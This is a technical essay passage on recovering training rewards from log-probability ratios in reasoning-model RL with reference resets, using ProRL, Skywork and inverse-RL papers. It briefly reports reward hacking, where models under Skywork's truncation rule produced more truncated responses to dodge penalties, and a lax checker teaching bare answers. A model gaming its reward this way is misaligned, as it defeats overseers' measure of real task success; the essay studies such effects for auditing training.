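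The reward also differs between domains. ProRL's 136,000 problems divide as follows:

| Domain | Problems | Score | First used in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40,000 | 1 or 0 | Run 1 |
| Science | 25,000 | 1 or 0 | Run 1 |
| Logic puzzles | 37,000 | Continuous | Run 1 |
| Programming | 24,000 | Fraction of tests passed | Run 1 |
| Instruction following | 10,000 | Continuous | Run 3 |

So 71,000 problems, slightly more than half, have continuous scores (own arithmetic). This mixture doesn't by itself prevent a reward interpretation, because log-ratios only compare responses to the same prompt and each prompt has one checker. But the stated reward has to match what each checker measures. If a prompt asks for a three-paragraph essay on machine learning, the checker counts the paragraphs and ignores the essay's quality.

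### How each kind of change enters the sum

If the engineers change the reward at a reset and both segments reach their optima, each reward adds its own term r_k/β_k to the sum. If they change it between two resets and the segment reaches its optimum, the result would not depend on a reward used only in the first part of that segment, because the Gibbs solution depends only on the reference policy and the final reward (own derivation).

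This matters for ProRL because the engineers mention no reset at the start of runs 3, 4 or 5. Suppose the only resets were the three known ones, and they came at the start of runs 2, 6 and 7. Runs 2 to 5 would then form a single segment, and its exact endpoint would include the full termination penalty even though half of those runs did not use it. The penalty would count in one of the four segments if the engineers dropped it after run 5, and in three if they kept it. With a reset at every boundary, it would count in two of eight segments if they dropped it and in five if they kept it (own arithmetic).

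When new prompts are added during training, some prompts have a reward in fewer segments than others. If each run counts as one segment, a mathematics problem has a reward in eight segments and an instruction-following problem in six. The same log-ratio would then correspond to a reward a third larger on the instruction-following problem, because the conversion factor is β/6 instead of β/8. The ratio is the same under the four-segment count, where the mathematics problem has a reward in four segments and the instruction-following problem in three (own arithmetic).

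Changing the number of responses does not change the Gibbs solution, which does not depend on how anyone samples. It does affect GRPO, whose normalisation already distorts the scale. On a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time, going from 16 responses to 32 lowers the share of groups that give no update from 85% to 72% and raises the effective weight of a correct answer from 3.73 to 5.13. On a prompt with a 50% success rate, the weight rises only from 1.93 to 1.97 (own arithmetic). Runs 6 and 7 therefore gave hard problems relatively more influence, even though the verifier did not change.

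### The length limit as a hidden reward

A limit on response length also changes the reward. If the model reaches the limit before it states an answer, the checker finds no answer and gives a zero. A response that would have reached a correct answer after the limit therefore loses its whole reward, while one that would have reached a wrong answer gets zero either way.

*ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this effect deliberately to shorten reasoning. It started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as ProRL and gave a reward of 1 only if a correct answer appeared within the first L tokens. With L at 4,000, the average response on four mathematics benchmarks fell from 10,355 tokens to 5,232, and average accuracy rose from 56.8% to 58.2%. When tested with a limit of 32,768 tokens, the model still averaged 8,301 tokens on the hard AIME problems, about twice the training limit.

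The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* separates the two ways in which a model can respond to such a limit. For each prompt,

expected reward = P(response fits within the limit) × accuracy of the responses that fit.

Training can raise either factor. At the start of Skywork's first stage, about 40% of responses exceeded the 8,000-token limit. Over the first 100 steps, the overall reward rose because fewer responses were cut off, while the accuracy of complete responses fell sharply. Log-ratios over those steps would mostly reflect a shift towards shorter responses, although the only stated reward was for correct answers.

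The Skywork team also tried to remove the effect by leaving truncated responses out of the advantage calculation. The share of truncated responses then grew, which the team regarded as a form of reward hacking. It probably grew because responses that ran past the limit avoided the negative advantage of a wrong answer (own inference). Accuracy with a 32,000-token limit did not improve either, so the team kept giving truncated responses zero reward.

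*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared several stages and reports a different result. Ignoring truncated responses helped at a limit of 8,000 tokens, helped less at 16,000, made almost no difference at 24,000 and hurt at 32,000. Both teams' results are consistent with a hidden term whose effect depends on how many responses hit the limit, so the effect can change during a run even if the limit stays the same.

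In ProRL, the length limit was about 8,000 tokens for seven runs and 16,000 for the last. With one exact segment per run, the sum would count the reward for a correct answer eight times if the answer fits within 8,000 tokens, once if it needs 12,000, and never if it needs 20,000 (own derivation). A correct 12,000-token answer would then score much closer to a wrong answer than to a short correct one. Yet ProRL tested the final model with a limit of 32,000 tokens, under which all three answers count as correct.

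The log-ratio of a long response is also spread unevenly across its tokens. During the first seven runs, the model never wrote past the 8,000-token limit, so no update acted directly on later tokens. At an exact optimum, those later tokens would have log-ratios of zero, and the limit would affect only the log-ratios of the tokens before it (own derivation).

The hidden term does not cover every response that fails to stop. If the model states a correct answer early and then repeats it until the limit, a checker that searches the unfinished text can find the answer and award a 1. *Scaling Up RL* does not explain how its checkers treated such responses, but if they earned a 1, that would be one reason the engineers needed a separate penalty in run 4 (own inference).

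### Correctness in three segments, termination in one

Suppose a run has three exact segments with β = 1. In all three, a correct answer earns a reward of 1, and the second also subtracts 1 from the reward of any response that fails to stop. For one prompt, the original model produces four kinds of response with the probabilities in the table (own arithmetic).

| Response | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | Total reward | Total log-ratio | Probability before | Probability after |
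|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, stops | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.33 | 20% | 75.4% |
| Correct, runs on | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 10% | 13.9% |
| Wrong, stops | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.67 | 50% | 9.4% |
| Wrong, runs on | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2.67 | 20% | 1.4% |

Correctness changes the total log-ratio by 3 and termination changes it by 1. No segment used this 3-to-1 weighting, since two gave termination no weight and the other weighted it the same as correctness.

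One can defend the 3-to-1 total as a fair summary of training. The third segment preserves the preference for stopping without rewarding it. The final model is exactly what a single segment would produce with β = 1/3, a reward of 1 for correctness and a deduction of 1/3 for running on. Like the earlier formatting bonus, this combined reward follows from the recipe alone, so it meets the criterion.

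The weights nevertheless depend partly on when the reference was reset. If the engineers had reset it once more in the middle of the second segment and changed nothing else, that segment would have become two. The total would then weight correctness 4 and termination 2, so termination would count half as much as correctness instead of a third as much, even though nobody's view of a good response had changed. ProRL's engineers reset the reference when a run faltered, so the weights would depend on when that happened.

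If runs stop far from their optima, as ProRL's first run almost certainly did on many prompts, the length of each run matters more than the number of resets. Suppose three runs last 600, 200 and 600 updates, with correctness rewarded in all three and termination only in the second. If both rewards push the log-odds at the same constant rate, correctness acts for 1,400 updates and termination for 200, so the weights are 7 to 1 (own arithmetic). Moving a reset within a stretch of training that uses the same reward would hardly change this ratio, but extending the second run would.

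The total is therefore a better guide to the final model's preferences than to the engineers' priorities. If the segments were exact, it gives the relative strength of two preferences in the final policy. Treating those strengths as the engineers' priorities also requires assuming that the engineers chose the number and length of the segments to express those priorities.

ProRL v2 would make that assumption hard to defend. NVIDIA added a bonus that falls along a cosine curve as a response approaches the token limit, and switched it on and off at regular intervals, for example 100 updates on and 500 off. The resets followed a separate schedule. Suppose a 3,000-step run uses that example schedule, starts with the bonus on, and counts each update as a step. With a reset every 300 steps, the bonus is always off when a segment ends, so a sum of exact segments would contain no length term. With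 a reset every 500 steps, the bonus is on at the end of one segment in six. In both cases, the model trains with the bonus for a sixth of the steps (own arithmetic).

A total can also hide the effect of a reward that mattered. In ProRL's third run, the model became more likely to repeat itself without stopping, although nothing suggests that a checker rewarded this. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques for reasoning models, describes a similar drift in which a growing share of the responses that exceeded the limit repeated themselves and could not stop. If run 3 made such an ending 2 nats more likely and runs 4 and 5 together made it 2 nats less likely, the changes would cancel, and comparing only the first and last models could not separate them. The sum would suggest that termination played no part in the training, even though the engineers penalised failure to stop for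 two runs.

### Prompts that supply no direct signal

An instruction-following prompt had no reward in ProRL's first two runs, but its log-ratios over those runs need not be zero. All prompts share the same weights. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) makes this precise with a quantity that compares two responses, each to its own prompt:

K = ∇ log π(y|x) · ∇ log π(y′|x′).

K is positive when a small weight update that makes y′ more likely also makes y more likely. Under plain gradient ascent on the reward, the change in log π(y|x) is an average of the rewards for responses to all training prompts, weighted by K. Part of the change comes from x itself and the rest from other prompts. If x is not in the training mix, the whole change comes from other prompts.

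*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, training converges to the Gibbs form on every training prompt and changes the parameters only along directions spanned by those prompts' features. The theorem does not guarantee the Gibbs form on other prompts. Log-ratios there depend on which features the prompts share with the training set, and so may not match the reward a checker would have given.

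The influence of other prompts can be large. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that training on a single problem can match the gains from training on thousands, and that the improvement carries over to other domains. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports a harmful case of training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one hard geometry problem, whose checker accepted a bare answer with no reasoning. After 58 steps, the average response had shrunk from 511 tokens to 46, and accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark had fallen from 65.0% to 48.4%. The log-ratios on benchmark problems would show a strong preference for bare answers, even though the model learned it entirely from a different problem.

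A correct response can even lose probability in this way. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) calls this negative interference, where a model assigns less probability to correct solutions to some problems as it learns to solve others. Someone who converted those log-ratios into rewards would conclude that training had penalised correct answers.

Prompts in the training mix can also lack a direct training signal. ProRL took its filter for always-solved and never-solved prompts from *DAPO* (2025), which refills the batch with other prompts. The geometry experiments also included training on 190 problems that the model had solved in all or none of 512 attempts, and the KL penalty then dominated the updates. ProRL's filter removes such prompts before the update, so neither the verifier nor the penalty acts on them directly (my inference). The log-ratio on a filtered prompt can change only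 through training on other prompts, with no direct signal to reverse the change.

The length limit partly determines which problems the filter removes. According to *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II* (2026), if the limit cuts off every response to a problem before the response reaches its only answer, all the rewards are zero and the group carries no information about correctness. A problem that needs 10,000 tokens of reasoning could therefore have been left out of ProRL's updates for the first seven runs and entered them in run 8, when the limit rose.

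Such exclusions are usually temporary. *ReNCE* (2026) notes that filtering keeps very hard problems out of early training and very easy ones out of later training, and that a filtered prompt can return as the policy changes. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted how often prompts passed such a filter with eight responses per group. Easy prompts contributed to an average of 5.26 updates per run, and prompts on which the model improved slowly contributed to 2.14. Each of the 156 prompts counted contributed to an update in at least one of the five runs. If log-ratios grow with the number of direct updates, as they do when training stops early, the easy prompts would show about two and a half times as much change for the same reward (own arithmetic, which ignores differences in update size).

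## Measuring the log-ratio on long responses

Measuring the summed log-ratio requires only the first and last models, however many resets lie between them. An investigator feeds a prompt and an existing response to each model and takes the logarithm of the probability it assigns to each token of the response, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Adding up these logarithms for each model and subtracting the first model's total from the last model's gives log(π_K/π_0). Neither model has to generate text, so scoring takes much less time than sampling.

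The log-ratio should include the end-of-response token. If a length limit cut the response off, the product of its token probabilities is the total probability of all responses that start with that text, and the log-ratio leaves out any change in how the model ends its answers. Small scoring errors also add up over a long response. If the scoring software overstates one model's log-probability by 0.001 nats per token, the total is off by 8 nats after 8,000 tokens (own arithmetic).

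### Which responses to score

For a given response, the log-ratio is exact up to rounding. The harder problem is to choose responses that represent what training changed.

The choice of which model to sample from can alone decide the sign of the average log-ratio. The average is KL(π_K‖π_0), which is never negative, when the samples come from the final model. It is −KL(π_0‖π_K), which is never positive, when they come from the original model. On the prompt that went from a 20% to an 83.4% success rate in three exact segments, the two averages are 0.93 and −0.97 (own arithmetic). Neither average shows what training rewarded, because that requires comparing different responses to the same prompt.

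The final model rarely answers a mastered prompt wrongly, so its samples often contain too few wrong responses for such a comparison. They may also contain wording that the original model almost never used, such as the answer tags in ProRL. Suppose the original model wrote the opening tag with a probability of e⁻¹², about one in 160,000. The tag would then add nearly 12 nats to the log-ratio of every tagged response from the final model, correct or wrong (own arithmetic). Comparing correct responses from the final model with wrong ones from the original would count those nats as a preference for correct mathematics.

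Samples from the original model have the opposite weakness. If it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, 10,000 samples still have a 37% chance of containing no correct response (own arithmetic). Reweighting the samples by π_K/π_0, so that they stand in for samples from the final model, doesn't help much. Shu and colleagues measure the cost by the average squared weight, which is the factor by which reweighting shrinks the effective number of samples. They show that this factor is at least

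(1−η)²/p,

where p is the original success rate and 1−η is the success rate of the policy that one wants to imitate. They state it for a Gibbs solution, but the inequality holds for any final model (own derivation). If the success rate rose from one in 10,000 to one half, 10,000 samples from the original model are worth at most four from the final one.

A better set takes half its responses from each model. It then contains both kinds of wording, so the investigator can compare tagged responses with other tagged responses. The reweighting factor relative to this mixture is π_K divided by the average of π_K and π_0, which never exceeds 2 (own derivation).

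For some problems, the log-ratio also has to be measured on solutions that neither the trained model nor the reference wrote. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained a one-billion-parameter model to prefer routes that visit every vertex of a graph once and return to the start. The log-ratio then ranked correct routes above incorrect ones in 99.3% of new cases, but the model could not write a single correct route. Training can raise a correct response's probability by a large factor and still leave it too low to sample, so samples from the two models would not have shown what the trained model had learned.

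### Noise over thousands of tokens

In a real model, correct responses to the same prompt have different total log-ratios, because each token's probability changed for reasons the final score does not explain. If these unexplained changes are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.1 nats per token, the standard deviation of the total is 0.1 nats times the square root of the number of tokens.

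The table shows how many correct and how many wrong responses one would need to detect a true gap of 1.3 nats, the change in log-odds calculated earlier for Zhang and Zhang's best schedule. A gap counts as detected when it is twice its standard error. The last column gives the factor by which reweighting samples from the original model would shrink the effective sample, assuming the log-ratios are normally distributed (own arithmetic).

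| Tokens | Standard deviation of the total | Responses needed of each kind | Reweighting loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.2 nats | 24 | 150 |
| 2,000 | 4.5 nats | 95 | 5 × 10⁸ |
| 8,000 | 8.9 nats | 379 | 6 × 10³⁴ |
| 16,000 | 12.6 nats | 757 | 3 × 10⁶⁹ |

Averaging can detect the gap at 8,000 tokens with hundreds of responses to one prompt, but reweighting is already unworkable at 2,000 tokens. If the unexplained changes are positively correlated, for instance because a whole response is in a style that training made more likely, the spread grows faster than the square root of the response length.

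Length can also bias the comparison. If training made every token 0.0005 nats less likely on average, a 2,000-token response would lose 1 nat and an 8,000-token response would lose 4. If the shorter response were the correct one, the 3-nat difference would look like a preference for correctness (own arithmetic). Comparing responses of similar length can reduce this bias.

Dividing each total by the number of tokens changes the quantity being measured. In the three-segment example, every correct response has a total of 1.43 nats. Per token, that is 0.0029 nats for a response of 500 tokens and 0.0002 for one of 8,000, so the shorter response's value is 16 times as large even though the totals are equal (own arithmetic).

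A few tokens may also dominate the total. *REOPD* (2026), which trains a student model on a teacher's token log-ratios, treats extreme peaks in them as a problem because multiplying all the log-ratios by one coefficient amplifies the peaks too. Anyone reporting a sum over thousands of tokens should therefore check how much of it comes from the largest terms.

### Coverage collapse

Samples from the final model can also miss the best response because training made it rare. Huang and colleagues call this problem coverage collapse, and their theoretical case for resets starts from it. They measure the coverage of a policy π by C_π, the average number of samples π needs to produce a best response. Coverage collapses when C_π becomes very large even though the expected reward is rising.

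An invented example shows how this can start. A model has a 10% chance of writing a program that passes every test, a 60% chance of writing one that passes nine tests in ten, and a 30% chance of writing one that passes none. If each program has its own adjustable parameter, one exact gradient step of size 1 on the expected score raises that score from 0.64 to 0.70 but lowers the perfect program's probability from 10% to 9.8% (own arithmetic). The nearly perfect program takes probability from both of the others because it is already common.

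Huang and colleagues construct a one-prompt problem in which the original model writes a best response with probability at least 1/6. Before plain policy-gradient training comes permanently within ε of the maximum reward (for ε at most 1/64), C_π grows to a value exponential in 1/√ε, and the number of training steps grows in proportion to C_π. Neither sampling noise nor interference between prompts causes this, because the gradients are exact and each response has its own parameter. At the worst point in such a run, the log-ratio for the highest-reward response would be strongly negative.

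However, this kind of collapse requires partial scores or several prompts. With a single prompt and a reward of 1 or 0, the expected reward equals the probability of a best response, so one cannot rise while the other falls (own derivation). The result therefore applies most directly to ProRL's programming problems, where a program could earn a fraction of the score. On its mathematics problems, updates on other prompts could still reduce success on a given prompt.

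Resets prevent the collapse if each segment ends close enough to its own Gibbs solution. For T segments, Huang and colleagues require the KL divergence between the segment's last model and that solution to be at most

1 / ( 64 C₀ T² log(eT) ),

where C₀ is the original model's coverage. Then, on most prompts, every model in the sequence writes a best response at least half as often as the original did. With eight segments and C₀ at 5, the tolerance is 0.000016 nats, and "most" means at least 71% of prompts (own arithmetic).

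This theorem makes no assumption about the network, but it gives no method for meeting the tolerance. For that, Huang and colleagues mostly rely on their simplified class of models and assume a reward that is linear in the models' fixed features. Their versions of PPO set β to about the largest possible reward. If the reward is at most 1, that is roughly 10,000 times ProRL's β. At ProRL's β, a model that still answers a prompt wrongly 10% of the time is about 1,000 nats from the Gibbs solution (own arithmetic). The guarantee therefore does not apply to ProRL, which may have kept good coverage for other reasons.

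They also treat a response as a single unit and acknowledge that ratios between policies can be large over a full response. With a β of 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, an exact segment can't change any response's log-probability by more than 1 nat, even if the response has thousands of tokens (own derivation). A measured change of 100 nats over eight such segments would show that not all of them were exact.

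### Responses with no probability to begin with

Resets can make rare correct responses easier to find. Shu and colleagues compare drawing all samples from the original model with dividing them equally among the models at the start of each segment. Suppose the original model solves a problem 1% of the time, β is 1, and there are three exact segments with 16 samples each. The chance of at least one correct response is then 83%, compared with 38% for 48 samples from the original model (own arithmetic).

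A reset cannot give positive probability to a response that had zero probability before, because the Gibbs formula multiplies the reference probability by a positive number. If the original model gives a response zero probability and the final model gives it some, the log-ratio is infinite, and so is KL(π_K‖π_0).

A language model normally gives every token a nonzero probability, so an exact zero usually comes from the sampling rules, some of which remove all but the most likely tokens. A response that contains a removed token has zero probability under the sampler but a nonzero probability under the model, so the investigator must decide whether to treat the sampler or the model as the policy. The sum is finite on every response only if both policies give every token a nonzero probability.

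In training, a response with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ is much like one with probability zero, because the model will never sample it. Updates on other responses may still raise its probability if they happen to favour its tokens. The log-ratio could then be hundreds of nats even though the verifier never scored the response (own inference).

### Small steps and a large total drift

Since each segment penalises drift only from its own reference, it can stay close to its starting point while the run ends far from the original model, as the three-segment example below shows. The middle column averages each segment's log-ratio over samples from the model at the end of that segment, which gives the segment's KL divergence. The last column averages the same log-ratios over samples from the final model (own arithmetic).

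| Segment | Segment's KL divergence | Average over the final model's samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.109 | 0.539 |
| 2 | 0.121 | 0.306 |
| 3 | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Sum | 0.315 | 0.930 |

Only the last column adds up to KL(π_3‖π_0), because all its averages use the same responses. In the first segment, the model still answered wrongly 60% of the time, and the negative log-ratios of those answers kept the KL divergence low. The final model answers wrongly only 17% of the time, so most of its samples are responses whose probability had grown.

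The gap between the total KL divergence and the sum of the segments' divergences widens when many small steps go in the same direction. Suppose each of 26 segments shifts a normal distribution by the same small amount in the same direction. KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so the total is 26 times the sum. If every shift is at right angles to the others, the total equals the sum (own derivation).

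No fixed multiple of the summed per-segment KL divergences is a safe upper limit on the final model's divergence from the original. Suppose the original model adopts a certain style with probability e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is conceivable for a choice that affects thousands of tokens. The first segment raises this probability to 0.1% and the second raises it to 50%. The KL divergences for the two segments are about 1 and 2.8 nats, but the final model's divergence from the original is about 499 nats (own arithmetic).

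Adding up the peaks between resets in ProRL's KL curve would therefore not give the drift from the original model. Measuring that drift requires scoring responses under the original model as well, preferably responses sampled from the final model.

### Log-ratios on unfamiliar responses

Responses written by people or by other models help fill gaps in coverage, but training may have changed their probabilities in ways that are mostly unrelated to quality. Most direct tests of this use models trained on human or AI preferences.

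Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared the log-ratio of models trained by direct preference optimisation with explicit reward models, which compute a score with an added output layer. They trained three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on one preference dataset at a time. On held-out data from the same source, the explicit model ranked response pairs more accurately in 52% of the comparisons. On data from other sources, it was more accurate in over 90% of them, and the log-ratio's accuracy was lower by 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most.

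In a more controlled test, they kept the prompts and replaced the responses with ones from a different model, and the log-ratio again did worse. They did not test code or reasoning tasks. The average loss is small enough that log-ratios might still be useful for ranking ordinary chat responses. But the criterion for the sum also requires the right scale, which ranking accuracy doesn't measure.

Razin and colleagues found a much larger failure and explained it. They trained models to prefer four sentences that express agreement over four that express disagreement. The log-ratio ranked every pair of the original sentences correctly. On paraphrases, its accuracy was about 2%, while explicit reward models scored 100%. Guessing would have given 50%, so training had made the agreeing paraphrases less likely relative to the disagreeing ones.

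Their analysis attributes this to the log-ratio's dependence on specific tokens. Raising the probability of one word takes probability from other words that could have appeared in its place, including synonyms. An explicit reward model instead scores the network's internal representation of the whole response, which is similar for sentences with similar meanings.

With larger datasets and six models of up to 8 billion parameters, log-ratios still did worse than explicit models on paraphrased and translated responses. But they did as well or better when the subject changed, for example from chat to mathematics or code.

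These models, including the ones trained on mathematics data, learned from fixed preference pairs. Reinforcement learning of a reasoning model instead repeatedly samples new responses, so it rewards many wordings of a correct solution, which may reduce the problem with paraphrases (own inference). But it also doesn't fit the log-ratio to any target, which could make the problem worse.

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) rewards the student with the log-ratio between the teacher after reinforcement learning and the same teacher before it. The paper justifies this reward with the Gibbs formula for a single reference policy and treats the reward's scale as unknown.

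*Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) argues that when a small student learns from a large teacher, the teacher should be compared with its own earlier version rather than with the student's starting model. For a teacher trained with resets, that earlier version would be π_0, so the student's reward would be the summed log-ratio (own inference).

The scale remains a practical problem. According to *REOPD*, the coefficient that multiplies the log-ratios must be chosen separately for each training setting, and *D²-OPD* (2026) notes that the distance between the student's target and the teacher depends on both this coefficient and the scale of the log-ratio. If a student improved with such a reward, that would be evidence only that the log-ratios have the right direction. Recovering the value of a correct answer also requires the factor that these methods leave to tuning.

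## What the original and final models alone cannot show

The first and last models are enough to calculate the total log-ratio, but the total contains no information about the models in between. Many training histories lead from the same first model to the same last one, and they can differ in what was rewarded, how strongly and in what order.

### Many histories between the same two models

Take any two end models, π_0 and π_K, that give every response some probability. Put any K−1 other policies with the same property between them, and choose any positive coefficients β_1 to β_K. Then define a reward for each segment:

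r_k(x,y) = β_k log( π_k(y|x)/π_{k−1}(y|x) ).

With this reward, the Gibbs formula gives π_k, so every segment reaches its optimum and the run ends at π_K (own derivation). Any choice of intermediate policies and coefficients is therefore a possible history, equally consistent with the original and final models.

Most of these histories have contrived rewards. But even if we allow only a fixed reward for correct answers, several recipes give the same result (own arithmetic):

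| Segments | β | Reward for a correct answer | Separation of correct from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 nats |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 nats |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 nats |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 nats |

If every segment is exact, all four recipes turn the same original model into the same final model. Swapping two exact segments with different rewards changes the model between them but not the final model.

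In real training, the order of the segments can affect the final model, because the responses a model samples in one segment depend on what it learned in the one before. But to work out the order from the final model, an investigator would need to know what each order would have produced, which means repeating the training.

The end models do determine a single history if the reward and β never changed and every segment was exact. In that case, after k segments,

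log π_k(y|x) = (1 − k/K) log π_0(y|x) + (k/K) log π_K(y|x) − c_k(x),

where c_k(x) depends only on the prompt (own derivation). But whether the reward changed is one of the things the investigator wants to find out.

### A habit that training added and then removed

Suppose the original model restates a problem before solving it in 20% of its responses. In segment 1, the reward raises the log-odds of this habit by 2, and in segment 2, a penalty lowers them by 2. The table compares this run with one that reverses the order of the changes and one that never trains the habit (own arithmetic).

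| History | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Total | Frequency at start, middle and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added, then removed | +2 | −2 | 0 | 20%, 65%, 20% |
| Removed, then restored | −2 | +2 | 0 | 20%, 3%, 20% |
| Never trained | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20%, 20%, 20% |

In the first history, a response that restates the problem has a log-ratio of 1.18 in segment 1 and −1.18 in segment 2. For a response that doesn't, the values are −0.82 and 0.82. Each response's log-ratios sum to zero. The three histories end with the same policy, so sampling from it could not distinguish them, whatever the prompt or number of samples.

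The total correctly shows that the final model restates problems no more often than the original did, but not whether training ever rewarded restating them. That would matter to someone checking whether a run had encouraged a bad habit that the engineers later noticed and suppressed, as may have happened with repetition in ProRL.

A training log would help a little, but it would not identify the habit. In the first history, the KL divergence would reach 0.47 nats by the end of segment 1 and 0.42 by the end of segment 2; in the third, it would stay at zero if nothing else changed (own arithmetic). To show that the policy had moved and come back close to its starting point, the log would also need to record the distance from the original model.

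Comparing only the original and final models also misses partial reversals. If segment 2 had lowered the log-odds by 1.5, the total change would be 0.5, the same as in a run that raised them by 0.25 in each of two segments.

Real training would rarely undo a change in a habit so precisely. The habit might return to 20% on average but remain more common on geometry problems, or the two models' weights might differ even where their outputs agree. Such differences could suggest that the habit had changed and then returned, but training on other problems could produce similar differences as side effects (own inference).

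### What intermediate checkpoints would add

With a checkpoint from the end of each segment, an investigator could calculate each segment's log-ratio separately and would see the +2 and the −2. If they also had the recipe, they could check, for each segment, whether the adjusted reward is constant across a prompt's responses. They could then identify a segment that missed its optimum, which an average over segments would hide.

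The same problem remains between any two neighbouring checkpoints. If a habit appears at step 100 of a 400-step segment and disappears by step 350, the models at either end of the segment don't show it. Saving checkpoints more often shortens the period in which a change can go unseen.

Engineers can't use the log-ratios alone to distinguish a large reward from a weak penalty, or an exact segment from one that stopped early, no matter how often they save the model. Nor can they use them to separate the effect of a prompt's own reward from the effect of rewards on other prompts.

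An investigator would need the reward code, the sampled responses and their scores, the settings and the optimiser state to settle these questions. With all of these, they could look up the reward directly, but the log-ratio would still be useful for measuring what the model learned from it.

### When the original model is missing too

With only the final model, there is no log-ratio at all, and the final policy is compatible with any reward. For any bounded reward r, define an original model by

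π_0(y|x) ∝ π_K(y|x) exp( −K r(x,y)/β ),

where ∝ means "proportional to". K exact segments with reward r then lead from this π_0 to π_K (own derivation). Take the earlier final model that answers a prompt correctly 83.4% of the time after three segments with β at 1. If a correct answer earned 1, the original success rate was 20%. If correctness earned nothing, it was 83.4%. If a correct answer cost 1, it was 99% (own arithmetic).

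An investigator might use a related model q in place of the missing original. The result is

log( π_K/q ) = log( π_K/π_0 ) + log( π_0/q ).

The second term is the difference between the substitute and the real starting point. If ProRL's starting model were missing, an obvious substitute would be the Qwen model that DeepSeek trained by distillation to produce it. But the log-ratio would then include everything the model learned in distillation, and we couldn't separate that from the effect of reinforcement learning using only the end models. ProRL doesn't have this problem, because DeepSeek released the distilled model.

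An intermediate checkpoint is a better substitute if one exists. The log-ratio between it and the final model exactly covers the part of the run after the checkpoint but leaves out everything before it.

### Inferring a reward from a learner

Inverse reinforcement learning studies how to infer a reward from behaviour. Most methods assume the behaviour comes from a near-optimal expert. A smaller line of work covers what one can infer from a learner that is still improving, a setting closer to a training run that stops before its optimum.

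These papers describe behaviour in terms of states and actions. For a language model, a state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, and an action is the next token. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as a complete response.

Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, introduced the setting. They assume that the learner receives a bonus for keeping its choices varied, with weight α, and that each new policy is the exact best response to the old policy's estimated future rewards. Given two consecutive policies π_1 and π_2, they recover

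r̄(s,a) = α log π_2(a|s) + αγ E_{s′}[ KL( π_1(·|s′) ‖ π_2(·|s′) ) ],

where s′ is the next state and γ sets how much later rewards count. This equals the true reward up to a term of the form f(s) − γE[f(s′)], which doesn't affect the optimal policy. It also requires knowing α, γ and how actions lead from one state to another.

If we treat a whole response as one action, there is no next state and the formula reduces to α log π_2. The earlier policy drops out because the bonus for variety, unlike ProRL's penalty, does not depend on a reference policy (own derivation). We therefore can't apply the formula directly to resets, but the Gibbs inversion serves the same purpose for them.

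In a small grid world, Jacq and colleagues tested the formula on a random policy, which scored −19.7, and one improvement of it, which scored 0.72. A new agent trained on the recovered reward scored 5.68, the same as an agent trained on the true reward.

In a harder version, the observer saw only 1,000 state–action pairs after each improvement. The table gives the learner's best score and the score of an agent trained on the recovered reward.

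| Learner's algorithm | Improvements observed | Learner | Observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy iteration, as assumed | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random improvements | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer did well even with some algorithms that violated its assumptions. It also assumed an α of 0.7, while the learners that used α had it at 0.3. Since the formula is proportional to α, this error alone would make the rewards about 2.3 times too large (own arithmetic). So a recovered reward can be good enough to train on even when its scale is wrong, but the criterion for interpreting summed log-ratios requires a known scale.

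Instead of assuming that each update reaches an optimum, Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume that the learner takes ordinary gradient steps. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights ω. At step t,

θ_{t+1} = θ_t + η_t J_t ω,

where θ_t are the policy's parameters, η_t is the learning rate, and the matrix J_t gives the effect of each parameter on the expected features. If the observer knows everything except ω, least squares gives it in closed form:

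ω̂ = ( Σ_t η_t² J_tᵀJ_t )⁻¹ Σ_t η_t J_tᵀ( θ_{t+1} − θ_t ).

This suits runs that stop early because it does not require any segment to reach its optimum. The features could be correctness and termination, for example, and estimating ω separately for different parts of a run could show when the engineers changed the reward (own inference).

The sums require the parameters at every step. If an observer has only the first and last parameters, and they differ so little that J_t hardly changed during the run, the total change is approximately J Σ_t η_t ω_t. From this, the observer can recover at most the average of the reward weights over the run, with each step weighted by its learning rate. At a constant learning rate, a feature with a weight of +1 for half the run and −1 for the other half would average to zero (own derivation).

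When the observer has only trajectories, Ramponi and colleagues first fit a policy to each batch and then estimate the learning rates and ω in turn. Doubling ω and halving every learning rate predicts the same updates, so the updates alone can't determine the scale of the reward (own derivation).

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024), Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues also start from trajectories alone. They assume that the learner uses REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, with a small learning rate that the observer knows. They represent the reward with a neural network, so they don't have to choose features in advance.

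Their method groups consecutive trajectories into bundles and fits one policy to each. It then trains the reward network to explain how the fitted parameters change from one bundle to the next. Larger bundles reduce sampling error but combine policies that differ more, and their error bound has separate terms for the two effects. A bundle that included a change of reward would mix behaviour from before and after the change (own inference).

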